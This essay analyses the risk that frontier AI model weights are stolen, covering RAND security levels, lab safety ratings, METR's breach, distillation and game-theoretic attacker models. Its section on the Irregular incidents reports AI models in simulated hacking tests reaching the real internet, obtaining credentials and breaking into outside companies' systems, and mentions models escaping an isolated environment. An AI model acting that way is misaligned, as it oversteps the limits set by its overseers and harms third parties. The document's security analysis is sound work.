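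A thief can't download an announced open-weight model until its developer publishes the weights. Z.ai delayed publishing those of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Such delays have been growing, and the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards commercial considerations, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. During the delay, the developer's own security matters, because a thief could take the model early. Some developers also stop publishing weights. Meta released its Llama models openly but kept Muse Spark closed. If the best open-weight developers all did the same, the freely available models would fall further behind, and labs that now have nothing worth stealing would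 start to count.

How much distillation helps is harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at how far it could help companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Among its evidence was a comparison of DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens of output, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The essay tentatively concluded that distillation could cut the computing power needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also noted that companies still need large-scale training by trial and error to build strong reasoning models,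 and that the leading labs can keep their best models away from distillers.

The extent of distillation was disputed throughout 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, as @IT reported. Model companies describe the practice as a breach of their terms of service, since lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued that K3 was too strong for distillation to have played more than a relatively small part, and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training. How much distillation contributed remains uncertain, because the accusers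 have a commercial or political interest and a model's quality is only indirect evidence of how its developer trained it.

The months-of-advantage calculation does not require that share. If distillation helped the open-weight developers, their measured lag already includes the benefit, and subtracting it again would count it twice. But the dispute does matter for future lags. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and if they work, open-weight models should fall further behind. If the lag grew to nine months, stealing imaginary lab C's original model would give a thief a three-month advantage. Closing off distillation would therefore make some poorly secured labs more attractive targets.

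Independent development is the slowest route, though it can be quicker than outsiders expect. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives both examples but doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because the leading labs can copy ideas too. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven.

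Having other ways to get a comparable model can reduce the time a thief saves by stealing one, but can't increase it. A government with capable AI companies therefore saves no more time by stealing a given model than a criminal group would, and may save less. The government may still get far more out of each month because it has more computing power to run the model.

### Chips, staff and time

Some thieves would lack the chips to run a stolen model. Kimi K3 is too large to run practically on local machines, according to @IT, and a thief who stole a closed model of similar size would face the same problem. However, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of leading models within a year, so someone with home equipment can usually wait instead of stealing.

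A better-equipped criminal could probably afford a single operation. AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost roughly $85 at Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A thief would have to rent or buy chips instead, and might use them less efficiently, but one attack would still cost an organised group little.

A government that wanted a stolen model to speed up its own research or serve a whole economy would need large data centres, which Chinese companies are short of. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A thief short of data centres could easily run a few copies of a stolen model but might still struggle to use it on the scale its owner does.

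The thief also needs people who can get the model running on unfamiliar equipment, connect it to the right tools and draw out its full ability. AISI said its setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Closed labs have teams that do this work, so a thief's first results may be worse than those of the lab's own customers.

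Getting stolen weights working takes time, and the model does not improve unless the thief can train it further. If open-weight models trail lab A by four months and the thief needs one month to get the weights working, the gain falls to three months for lab A's model and one month for lab B's. If the thief needs three months, only lab A of the three is still worth stealing from, and the relevant theft probability is A's 5%.

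### LLaMA and Miqu

The leaks that RAND counted as one or arguably two losses of a leading model look less serious by these tests. In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a public forum. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, after the leak. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, while even Llama 2-70B, the improved successor that Meta published in July, scores 113, so the leak did not expose the frontier of its day. It probably gave the public a better model than any it could then download, but only for about four and a half months, until Meta released Llama 2 for download. An absolute test would almost certainly have excluded LLaMA, since it was far too weak for the kind of network attack that AISI now simulates.

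The other case came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to a public website. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that it was an old model Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. GPT-4 still led the Capabilities Index, in the last weeks of what Epoch AI describes as the longest lead on record. Miqu was good for a model that people could download, but much of its value came from weights Meta had already published.

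## Rating each lab's security, and the weaknesses labs share

After identifying which labs have models worth stealing, we need to judge how hard it would be to steal from each one. We skipped this step for labs A, B and C by inventing their theft probabilities. To judge a real company, outsiders have only its own policies, a few independent ratings and any incidents that become public. Most of this material is about things other than security, such as how the company manages risk in general.

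### RAND's five security levels

RAND built a scale for rating security in the 2024 report that singled out weights as the thing to protect. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level for each class. A system reaches a level if it could probably stop attackers of that class. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Some of the measures RAND expects |
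|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random | Login checks with more than one factor, basic staff training, logs of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers and never on staff computers, outside security reviews, checks on suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A programme against insider threats, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
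| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers of defence |

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the strongest states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder attackers that capable. So RAND hedged its definition of SL5, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

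Each level refers to a class of attacker, so how secure a lab is depends on who is attacking it. A lab at SL3 could probably keep out a criminal syndicate but might well lose its weights to a leading intelligence service. The risk from an intelligence service also depends on how much it wants the model. RAND thought the top states could each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but could give the highest priority to only a handful. A model therefore needs SL5 if it is among a state's few most wanted targets, but SL4 may be enough if it is a lower priority.

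RAND also assumed that the attacking state is foreign and works in secret. Some intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic targets, and a lab in such a country would have much more trouble protecting its weights.

A level describes a single system, and one lab may run several systems. RAND considered models being trained, used in research, used by the lab's own staff, offered to the public and installed on a customer's premises. The same weights may be held in more than one of these settings under different protection. A level also doesn't specify the probability of theft. "Probably" could describe a yearly theft probability of 5% or 30%, so the scale can sort labs into broad groups but can't separate labs with similar risks. Imaginary labs A and B, at 5% and 10%, might well share a level.

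### Routes into a lab

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, defeating the access control system, and bypassing the main defences, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, spying on isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people.

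According to RAND, extra spending on one group does not make up for a gap in another. Each group can offer a separate path to the weights, so something like the weakest-link rule applies inside a lab as well as between labs. Suppose lab B meets SL4 standards for eight groups but only SL2 standards against attempts to recruit or pressure people (these ratings are invented). Its average is almost SL3.8, but RAND's SL2 does not account for insiders, so criminals who can bribe an employee face far weaker defences than the average suggests.

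The weak route matters only if the attacker can use it. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for its three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A lab that wants protection only from criminals can reasonably put off defending against those eight.

### What outsiders know about present levels

RAND's report offers some evidence about the industry, though it dates from mid-2024. RAND interviewed experts including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. It concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. It also listed urgent steps that frontier labs had not yet fully carried out, most of them feasible within about a year. These included cutting the number of people with access to the weights, gathering all copies into a few monitored systems and running insider threat programmes.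 Insider threat programmes are an SL3 measure, so the leading labs as a group probably fell short of full SL3 at the time.

RAND has since extended this work. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 sites where trained models would run, with some connections that carry data in only one direction. The design limits connectivity and software for the sake of security. It shows a possible way to reach SL5 but isn't evidence that any lab has done so. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds a parallel five-level scale for algorithmic secrets, with 44 methods of attack, so a lab can have one rating for its weights and another for these secrets.

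The labs' own policies are more recent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, covers 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies weight security as one of the elements their policies share. The companies set capability thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks, and describe security measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights. The policies set out what each company promises to do, which lets outsiders criticise it for doing less, but they don't show that its defences work.

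SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, has examined how substantial these promises are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, that cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. In SaferAI's company ratings that year, no company did better than "weak": Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A higher score means that a company has made fuller commitments about risk in general, so a company with strict security but a vague policy would score badly.

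The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded them from A to F. The table shows the overall grades, the grades for safety frameworks, and which companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
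| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The companies clearly differ in how much they commit to and disclose. But the index is a poor guide to how well they protect model weights from theft, because none of its 37 indicators is about that. The indicators cover matters such as watermarking, military use, whistleblowing and tests for dangerous capabilities. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores also do not certify how safely individual models perform. For DeepSeek and Mistral, theft is irrelevant to any model whose weights the company has already published.

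*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes another ranking, for which FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to get round the safeguards of four leading models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The ranking is useful for judging misuse through the public interface, but its name could mislead readers into thinking it also covers theft. A thief with the weights does not need that interface, so a model could top the ranking and still be easy to steal.

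None of these sources settles whether Anthropic's weights are harder to steal than Google DeepMind's or Meta's. A rating that reflects this uncertainty would usually be a range. Suppose, using invented figures, that the public evidence fits any yearly theft probability from 3% to 20% for lab A, from 5% to 30% for lab B and from 20% to 60% for lab C. An outsider could then say with some confidence that C is less secure than A, but couldn't rank A and B or entirely rule out that B is less secure than C.

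### Promised and verified security

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that more openness would narrow these ranges only a little, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret the rest. Most outside assessments use public information and public products. When a company grants deeper access, it usually negotiates a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. The paper adds that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

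It proposes instead that independent experts examine non-public evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It sets out four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies and are separate from RAND's security levels. AAL-1 is the best current practice. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, needs more access and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, so any verified rating today still depends partly on the lab's honesty.

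Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing. But readers can check the paper's central point, that a lab cannot publish a full account of its defences without helping attackers, without trusting those contributors. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so a rating should include the date it was made as well as the kind of attacker it assumes.

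### Hosts, software and data suppliers

Labs also depend on other companies, often the same ones. A lab that rents computing power keeps its weights on somebody else's machines. This can improve security. RAND found that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. But if two labs use the same provider, an intruder or a corrupt employee there might be able to reach both sets of weights.

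Shared software creates a similar exposure, because two labs with no business connection may run the same program with the same undiscovered flaw. RAND distinguished flaws that affect one target from flaws in widely used programs. The second kind is harder to find, but a state that finds one can use it in many operations with little extra effort. RAND's examples include WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

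Data suppliers mainly endanger research secrets. Labs buy some training data from commercial aggregators, and a supplier may be able to guess from a lab's purchases what the lab is trying to teach its models. Customers can also be a weak point, as the Miqu leak showed.

RAND's SL3 requires a lab's supply chain to be as secure as the lab itself. Leaving suppliers out can change how the labs rank. Suppose the invented 5% for lab A covers only A's own systems, and a host with a copy of its weights adds a separate 10% chance of theft. The chance that neither loses the weights is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so A's theft probability is 14.5%. If the 10% for lab B already includes its suppliers, B is safer than A. A weakness at a supplier both labs use would also make thefts from the two labs likely to happen together, which affects how to combine their probabilities.

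### METR's two incidents

Several labs give outside evaluators, including METR, access to models and confidential information to test for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its security controls, which included security tests and audits at least once a year, regular reviews of who had access to what, and advice from outside experts. These controls also helped it obtain a standard security certificate. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had exploited a lapse in March and begun a larger campaign in May.

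In the March incident, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an application whose login check could fail without warning. An attacker found the server and took a key to a developer's public models on METR's account. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal testing produces very heavy usage and many spurious errors.

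In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They probed METR's public systems with AI agents and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route to unpublished evaluation data, which mistakenly included output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had touched the faulty service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything private.

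METR sorts its information into four grades, which help to show what was at stake:

| Grade | What it contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys to those models | Attackers stole and used one key |
| Sensitive model access | Output from private models, and keys to private models or to models without their usual safeguards | Some output was accessible in principle; METR believes nobody took it |
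| Highly sensitive information | Labs' secrets, such as model architectures, training processes and release dates | METR believes nobody reached it |

None of the four grades includes model weights, so a complete breach of METR would probably not have given a thief a copy of a model. It might have let the thief use unreleased models, or learn several labs' secrets, without attacking any lab directly. METR called the incidents near misses. The account is METR's own, although its security consultant validated the findings on the March theft. METR also showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request.

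### Four labs and one contractor

The other case of 2026 concerns Irregular, an Israeli company that runs simulated hacking exercises to test AI models. During these exercises, models from four of its customers reached the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The fullest first-hand account from a lab is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs and three outside organisations. It had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did have access. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

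Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar case the day before, separate from the better-known attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw.

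Google's case was the last to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* that the model had found public information, guessed credentials and stopped in all three instances.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the customers' disclosures to one underlying issue. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for an exercise without realising that it matched a real web address, and they had left internet access on. The models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the incidents reflect one faulty test environment rather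 than four labs losing control of their models, and so concern how labs manage suppliers, not what models can do.

Constantin's reading is mostly right but may be too lenient on the labs. Irregular traced the issue to a single exercise, while Anthropic described three incidents in three different exercises. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, though its scale is about protecting weights rather than containing models.

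These accounts contain no evidence that anyone stole weights. Anthropic ran the tests on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems or leaked a customer's data. The case matters to a security rating because one supplier's mistake affected four of the most capable labs within a few months. Someone who rated each lab separately, using only its own policies, would have missed it. Irregular was not an obviously weak choice either, since its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report that defines the five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

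### Counting incidents

The number of incidents a lab discloses depends on how hard it looks for them and how willing it is to publish them, so comparing labs by their disclosures can mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that lab A has four incidents in a year, finds three and announces all three, while lab C has ten, finds two and announces one. An outsider who counted announcements would conclude that A was three times worse than C, although C had two and a half times as many incidents.

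A lab that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some, as Google's case shows. Google knew about its three cases in July but disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, as Willison (2026) noted. Google's explanation was that the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. In August, Google would have looked like the one large customer of Irregular that had escaped the problem. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had given a public clue that Google might also be affected, by noting that Irregular's website listed it as a customer.

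The lack of public reports is even less reassuring about theft by states, because a foreign intelligence service could have stolen a lab's weights without the public finding out. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND added that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

The opposite mistake would be to rate Anthropic as less secure because it has disclosed more of these test incidents in detail than the other labs. It has disclosed more partly because it searched for them after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A later, wider search brought the total to four, and covered 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reported that this search found no other cases of similar or worse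 severity, and that METR would investigate independently with wide access to the transcripts. Such a search is some evidence of good monitoring, even though it adds to the list of known failures.

The kind of incident matters too, and a single tally would ignore it. The Next Web also reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. This is more direct evidence of how well a lab controls access than a test model getting onto the internet, though using a model still falls far short of copying its weights.

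Labs are easier to compare when they publish how many runs they reviewed. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A lab that reported only three bad runs would have a higher rate if it had reviewed fewer than about 70,000.

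## Combining the labs when the attacker chooses the target

The chance that somebody steals a model depends on the theft probabilities for labs A, B and C, how many labs the attacker tries, and how the attacker picks them. The strict weakest-link claim puts this chance at C's 40%, which is correct for only one type of attacker.

Suppose the invented figures of 5%, 10% and 40% are an attacker's chances of stealing each lab's model after spending a year on that lab alone. Suppose also, for now, that the three models would be equally useful to the attacker.

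### Three attackers

An attacker who tries one lab, picked at random, succeeds with the average of the three probabilities, which is 18.3%. An attacker who knows that C is the weakest and tries only C has a 40% chance. A persistent attacker tries all three. If the outcome at one lab has no bearing on the outcome at another, the chance that all three keep their weights is the product of their separate chances of doing so, and the attacker succeeds in every other case:

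1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60) = 1 − 0.513 = 48.7%

This is the any-theft probability, the chance that the attacker obtains the weights of at least one capable lab within the period. It is higher than 40%, so the group is less safe than its weakest lab when the attacker is persistent. The minimum rule understates the risk because it leaves out A and B, each of which gives the attacker another chance. If C's model offers nothing that thieves can't get elsewhere, C is excluded from the calculation and the any-theft probability is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%.

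The best use of a security budget changes with the attacker too.

| Attacker | Chance of a theft now | If C improves to 10% | If A becomes perfectly secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a random lab | 18.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| One attempt at the weakest lab | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Independent attempts at all three labs | 48.7% | 23.1% | 46% |

The rule is summation against the random attacker, because cutting any lab's theft probability by one percentage point lowers the average by a third of a point. The rule is weakest-link against the attacker who goes straight for C. Against the persistent attacker it is weaker-link, and fairly mild, because cutting C's theft probability by a point lowers the probability of any theft by 0.86 points, while cutting A's by a point lowers it by 0.54. The main reason to spend at C is that it has far more room to improve than A, which has only five points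 left to remove.

### Attackers with few attempts or poor information

Few attackers can mount a serious year-long operation against every lab. The table gives the chance of at least one theft for attackers who can try one, two or three labs, again assuming that outcomes are independent.

| Labs the attacker can try | Attacker knows which labs are weakest | Attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|
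| 1 | 40% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 46% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 48.7% | 48.7% |

Knowing the ranking more than doubles the chances of an attacker with one attempt, but does not help an attacker who can try all three. Keeping the ranking secret therefore helps mainly against attackers with few attempts. Public evidence is a poor guide to how real labs rank, but an intelligence service may know more than the public, since it can probe the labs' systems or recruit an employee before deciding where to concentrate its efforts.

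These figures assume that attacking an extra lab doesn't reduce the effort at the others. An attacker with a fixed number of skilled hackers would have to divide them. If spreading them over three labs cut the chance of success at each to a third, the any-theft probability would be only 17.6%, and the attacker would do better attacking only C. Spreading out is better only if the attacker keeps at least about 80% of the original chance at each lab. The 48.7% figure therefore suits an attacker with enough hackers to attack all three labs at full strength, such as a large intelligence service, while the 40% figure suits a smaller group that knows which lab is weakest.

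Making more attacks can also increase the attacker's risks. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags (2009) model attackers who gain from compromising their targets but may suffer penalties for stepping up their activity. A failed attempt may also warn the other labs. Suppose the thief tries C first and, if that attempt fails, C's report helps A and B halve their theft probabilities. The probability of any theft then falls from 48.7% to 44.4%. The drop is modest because the thief has already tried the lab where theft was most likely to succeed.

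Limits of this kind help explain why most internet users with poor security come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that someone who attacks users en masse faces a sum-of-effort defence rather than a weakest-link one, because the attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Frontier labs get little protection from this, because there are only a few of them and one model can be valuable enough to justify months of work on a single company.

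### Thefts that happen together

The 48.7% also depends on the labs' fates being independent, which shared software and suppliers make doubtful. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker finds a flaw in a program that all three labs use, and that this flaw opens all three. Let it account for the whole of A's risk. B and C have other, unrelated weaknesses that bring their totals to 10% and 40%, as before. If the attacker doesn't find the flaw, A is safe, B keeps its weights with probability 0.90/0.95 and C with probability 0.60/0.95. The any-theft probability is then:

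1 − 0.95 × (0.90/0.95) × (0.60/0.95) = 43.2%

Suppose also that any attack that would work against B would work against C. Trying A and B as well as C then doesn't improve the attacker's chance of stealing from at least one lab, and the any-theft probability falls to C's 40%. So the weakest-link rule can be exactly right even for a persistent attacker, provided that every attack that would defeat A or B would also defeat C.

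Thefts could also coincide less often than they would by chance. Some attackers may be good at bribery and others at hacking, with each skill useful against a different lab. In the extreme case, where no attacker could succeed at more than one lab, the probability of at least one theft is the sum of the three figures, 55%. An analyst who trusts the three theft probabilities but knows nothing about their correlation can therefore say that this probability lies between 40% and 55%.

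The any-theft probability fell from 48.7% towards 40% because the calculation held each lab's own theft probability fixed and changed only the overlap. A new 5% flaw common to all three labs, on top of their existing weaknesses, would instead raise the any-theft probability to 51.3%. Overlap also raises the probability that the attacker robs all three labs, from 0.2% with independent outcomes to 5% with the shared flaw. A criminal group that needs one model gains little from stealing the other two, but this increase should matter a great deal to a government worried about losing three companies' research at once.

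### When the strongest lab is the better target

If the labs' models differ, an attacker with one attempt has to weigh the chance of stealing each model against its value. One way is to multiply each theft probability by the months of advantage the stolen model would bring. In the table, A leads, B is two months behind and C is six months behind. The left column gives the lag of the best model the thief could otherwise use.

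| Lag of the thief's best alternative | Expected months gained at A | At B | At C | Best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | A |
| 4 months | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | A or B |
| 6 months | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| 9 months | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.20 | C |

A thief is eight times as likely to succeed at C as at A, so A is more attractive only if stealing its model gains the thief more than eight times as many months of progress. That happens easily when C's model is barely ahead of what the thief already has. Two thieves can therefore choose different labs. A state whose own companies trail by three months would do better to target A, the best-defended lab, while a criminal group whose best alternative trails by nine months would do better to target C.

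If C narrows its gap with the leader to one month while the best alternative is four months behind, the expected gain at C rises from zero to 1.2 months, six times the expected gain at A. If all three models have the one capability a criminal wants, only the theft probabilities matter.

### Sending the thief next door

The labs can influence the attacker's choice. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, studied what happens when an attacker hits only the least protected player, which they called the weakest-target game. Each of N players chooses a level of protection, e, and a level of self-insurance, s, both between 0 and 1. Protection makes a successful attack less likely. Self-insurance, such as keeping backups, makes it less costly. On average, a player who starts with wealth M ends up with:

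U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

Here p is the probability of an attack, L is the loss it causes, and b and c are the unit costs of protection and self-insurance. H is the protection the player ends up with. In a weakest-link game, H is the lowest e in the group for every player. In the weakest-target game, H is 0 for whoever has the lowest e and 1 for everyone else, who escape unharmed.

No fixed set of choices is stable in this game. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would cost a player 10 on average (pL = 10) and full protection costs 4 (b = 4). If A and B have protection of 0.50 and C has 0.49, C can escape the attack by moving to 0.51, which costs only 0.08. A and B are now the weakest, so they raise their protection above C's. This continues until all three reach full protection, when they are equally weak and the attacker hits them all. One of them then does better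 by dropping its protection to zero and saving the 4. After that, the other two need only a token amount.

In the only equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), players choose at random. As long as insurance costs no more than the expected loss, each player fully self-insures with probability 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1)), where c is the cost of insurance, pL is the expected loss and N is the number of players. If insurance costs half the expected loss, the probability is 29% for three players and 7% for ten. In larger groups, players are more willing to gamble that someone else will be the weakest.

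Grossklags and colleagues also analysed a version in which an attack on the weakest player fails with probability e, which is closer to a real lab's situation. Full protection by every player is then stable if protection costs no more than self-insurance. If it costs more, the players again choose at random.

Their most surprising result is that the players nearly always spend more on protection than a central planner would want. The planner would leave one player with no protection and give the rest barely more than none. This plan would not work for AI labs, because the model assumes that the whole loss falls on the victim. A government that left lab C unprotected would save A and B some money but let the thief take a dangerous model. The model also assumes that the players are identical, choose at the same time and pay a constant price for each unit of protection.

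A milder version of the sacrifice may be useful. Grossklags and colleagues point to honeypots, which are computers set up to lure attackers away from valuable targets and reveal their methods. A lab could presumably plant a worthless set of weights for the same purpose.

Deflection, in which one defender's investment sends the attacker to another, is the part of the model that clearly matters for labs. Suppose a thief has one attempt and knows which lab is easiest to steal from. If C cuts the chance that an attempt on it succeeds from 40% to 8%, the thief turns to B, whose 10% is now the highest. C's own risk falls by 40 points, to zero, but the chance of a theft somewhere falls by only 30, because B's risk rises from zero to 10%. Any money C spent on getting from 10% to 8% benefited only C.

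Many models of computer security assume the opposite effect. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, treat one user's spending as a benefit to the others, because a well-protected computer is less likely to catch an infection and pass it on. Both effects could occur among labs. Better defences at a shared supplier protect all its customers, while better defences on one lab's own servers may only send the attacker to another lab.

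Deflection does not undo the benefit to the public in the example. A thief who picks the most rewarding target could already have gone to B when C was weak, but preferred C, so being pushed to B cannot leave the thief better off. The public can lose only if the thief ranks the models differently from how harmful their theft would be. For example, a gang that wants a model for fraud might have been content with C's, but after deflection might steal B's, which could also help somebody to design a pathogen.

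### One defender with many fronts

A government trying to keep every lab safe has a harder task than any single lab. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. They found that multiple fronts put the defender at a considerable disadvantage. With enough fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and defenders sometimes surrender without any effort.

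*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) restates the model with its formulas. If the attacker spends x_A at a front and the defender spends x_D, the defender holds it with probability x_D/(x_A + x_D). Given the spending, the outcome at each front is independent of the others. The attacker values a single breakthrough at v_A, and the defender values holding all n fronts at v_D. The attacker spreads its spending evenly across all n fronts because each additional unit at a front raises the chance of breaking through there by less than the one before.

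If the defender's stake v_D is at least (n − 1) times the attacker's stake v_A, the defender also covers every front equally and holds each with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D). If v_D is smaller than that, the defender fights with probability v_D/((n − 1)v_A) and otherwise spends nothing. The table gives the results for a defender with five times as much at stake as the attacker.

| Number of fronts | Chance that the defender fights | Chance of holding each front when fighting | Overall chance of holding every front |
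|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 6 | 100% | 83% | 33% |
| 10 | 56% | 90% | 19% |

The decline comes from the same multiplication that gave 48.7% for the three labs, except that both sides now choose how hard to try. It is smaller when the defender has much more at stake than the attacker. With a hundred times as much at stake, a defender would hold three fronts with a probability of 97%. Society's stake may well be that much larger than a criminal's if the theft could lead to a catastrophe, but a rival state that hopes to catch up may value the model almost as highly as the government defending it. The labs also spend their own money on security, so a real government does not start from nothing.

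Whether attackers spread out in practice is less certain. Kovenock and colleagues compared the model with a rival model in which the side that commits more force to a target always wins it. In the rival model, the attacker should strike at most one target, chosen at random, with an unpredictable amount of force. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) attributes the difference to the role of luck in each model. When luck affects the outcome at each target enough, the attacker doesn't need to be unpredictable and attacks every target.

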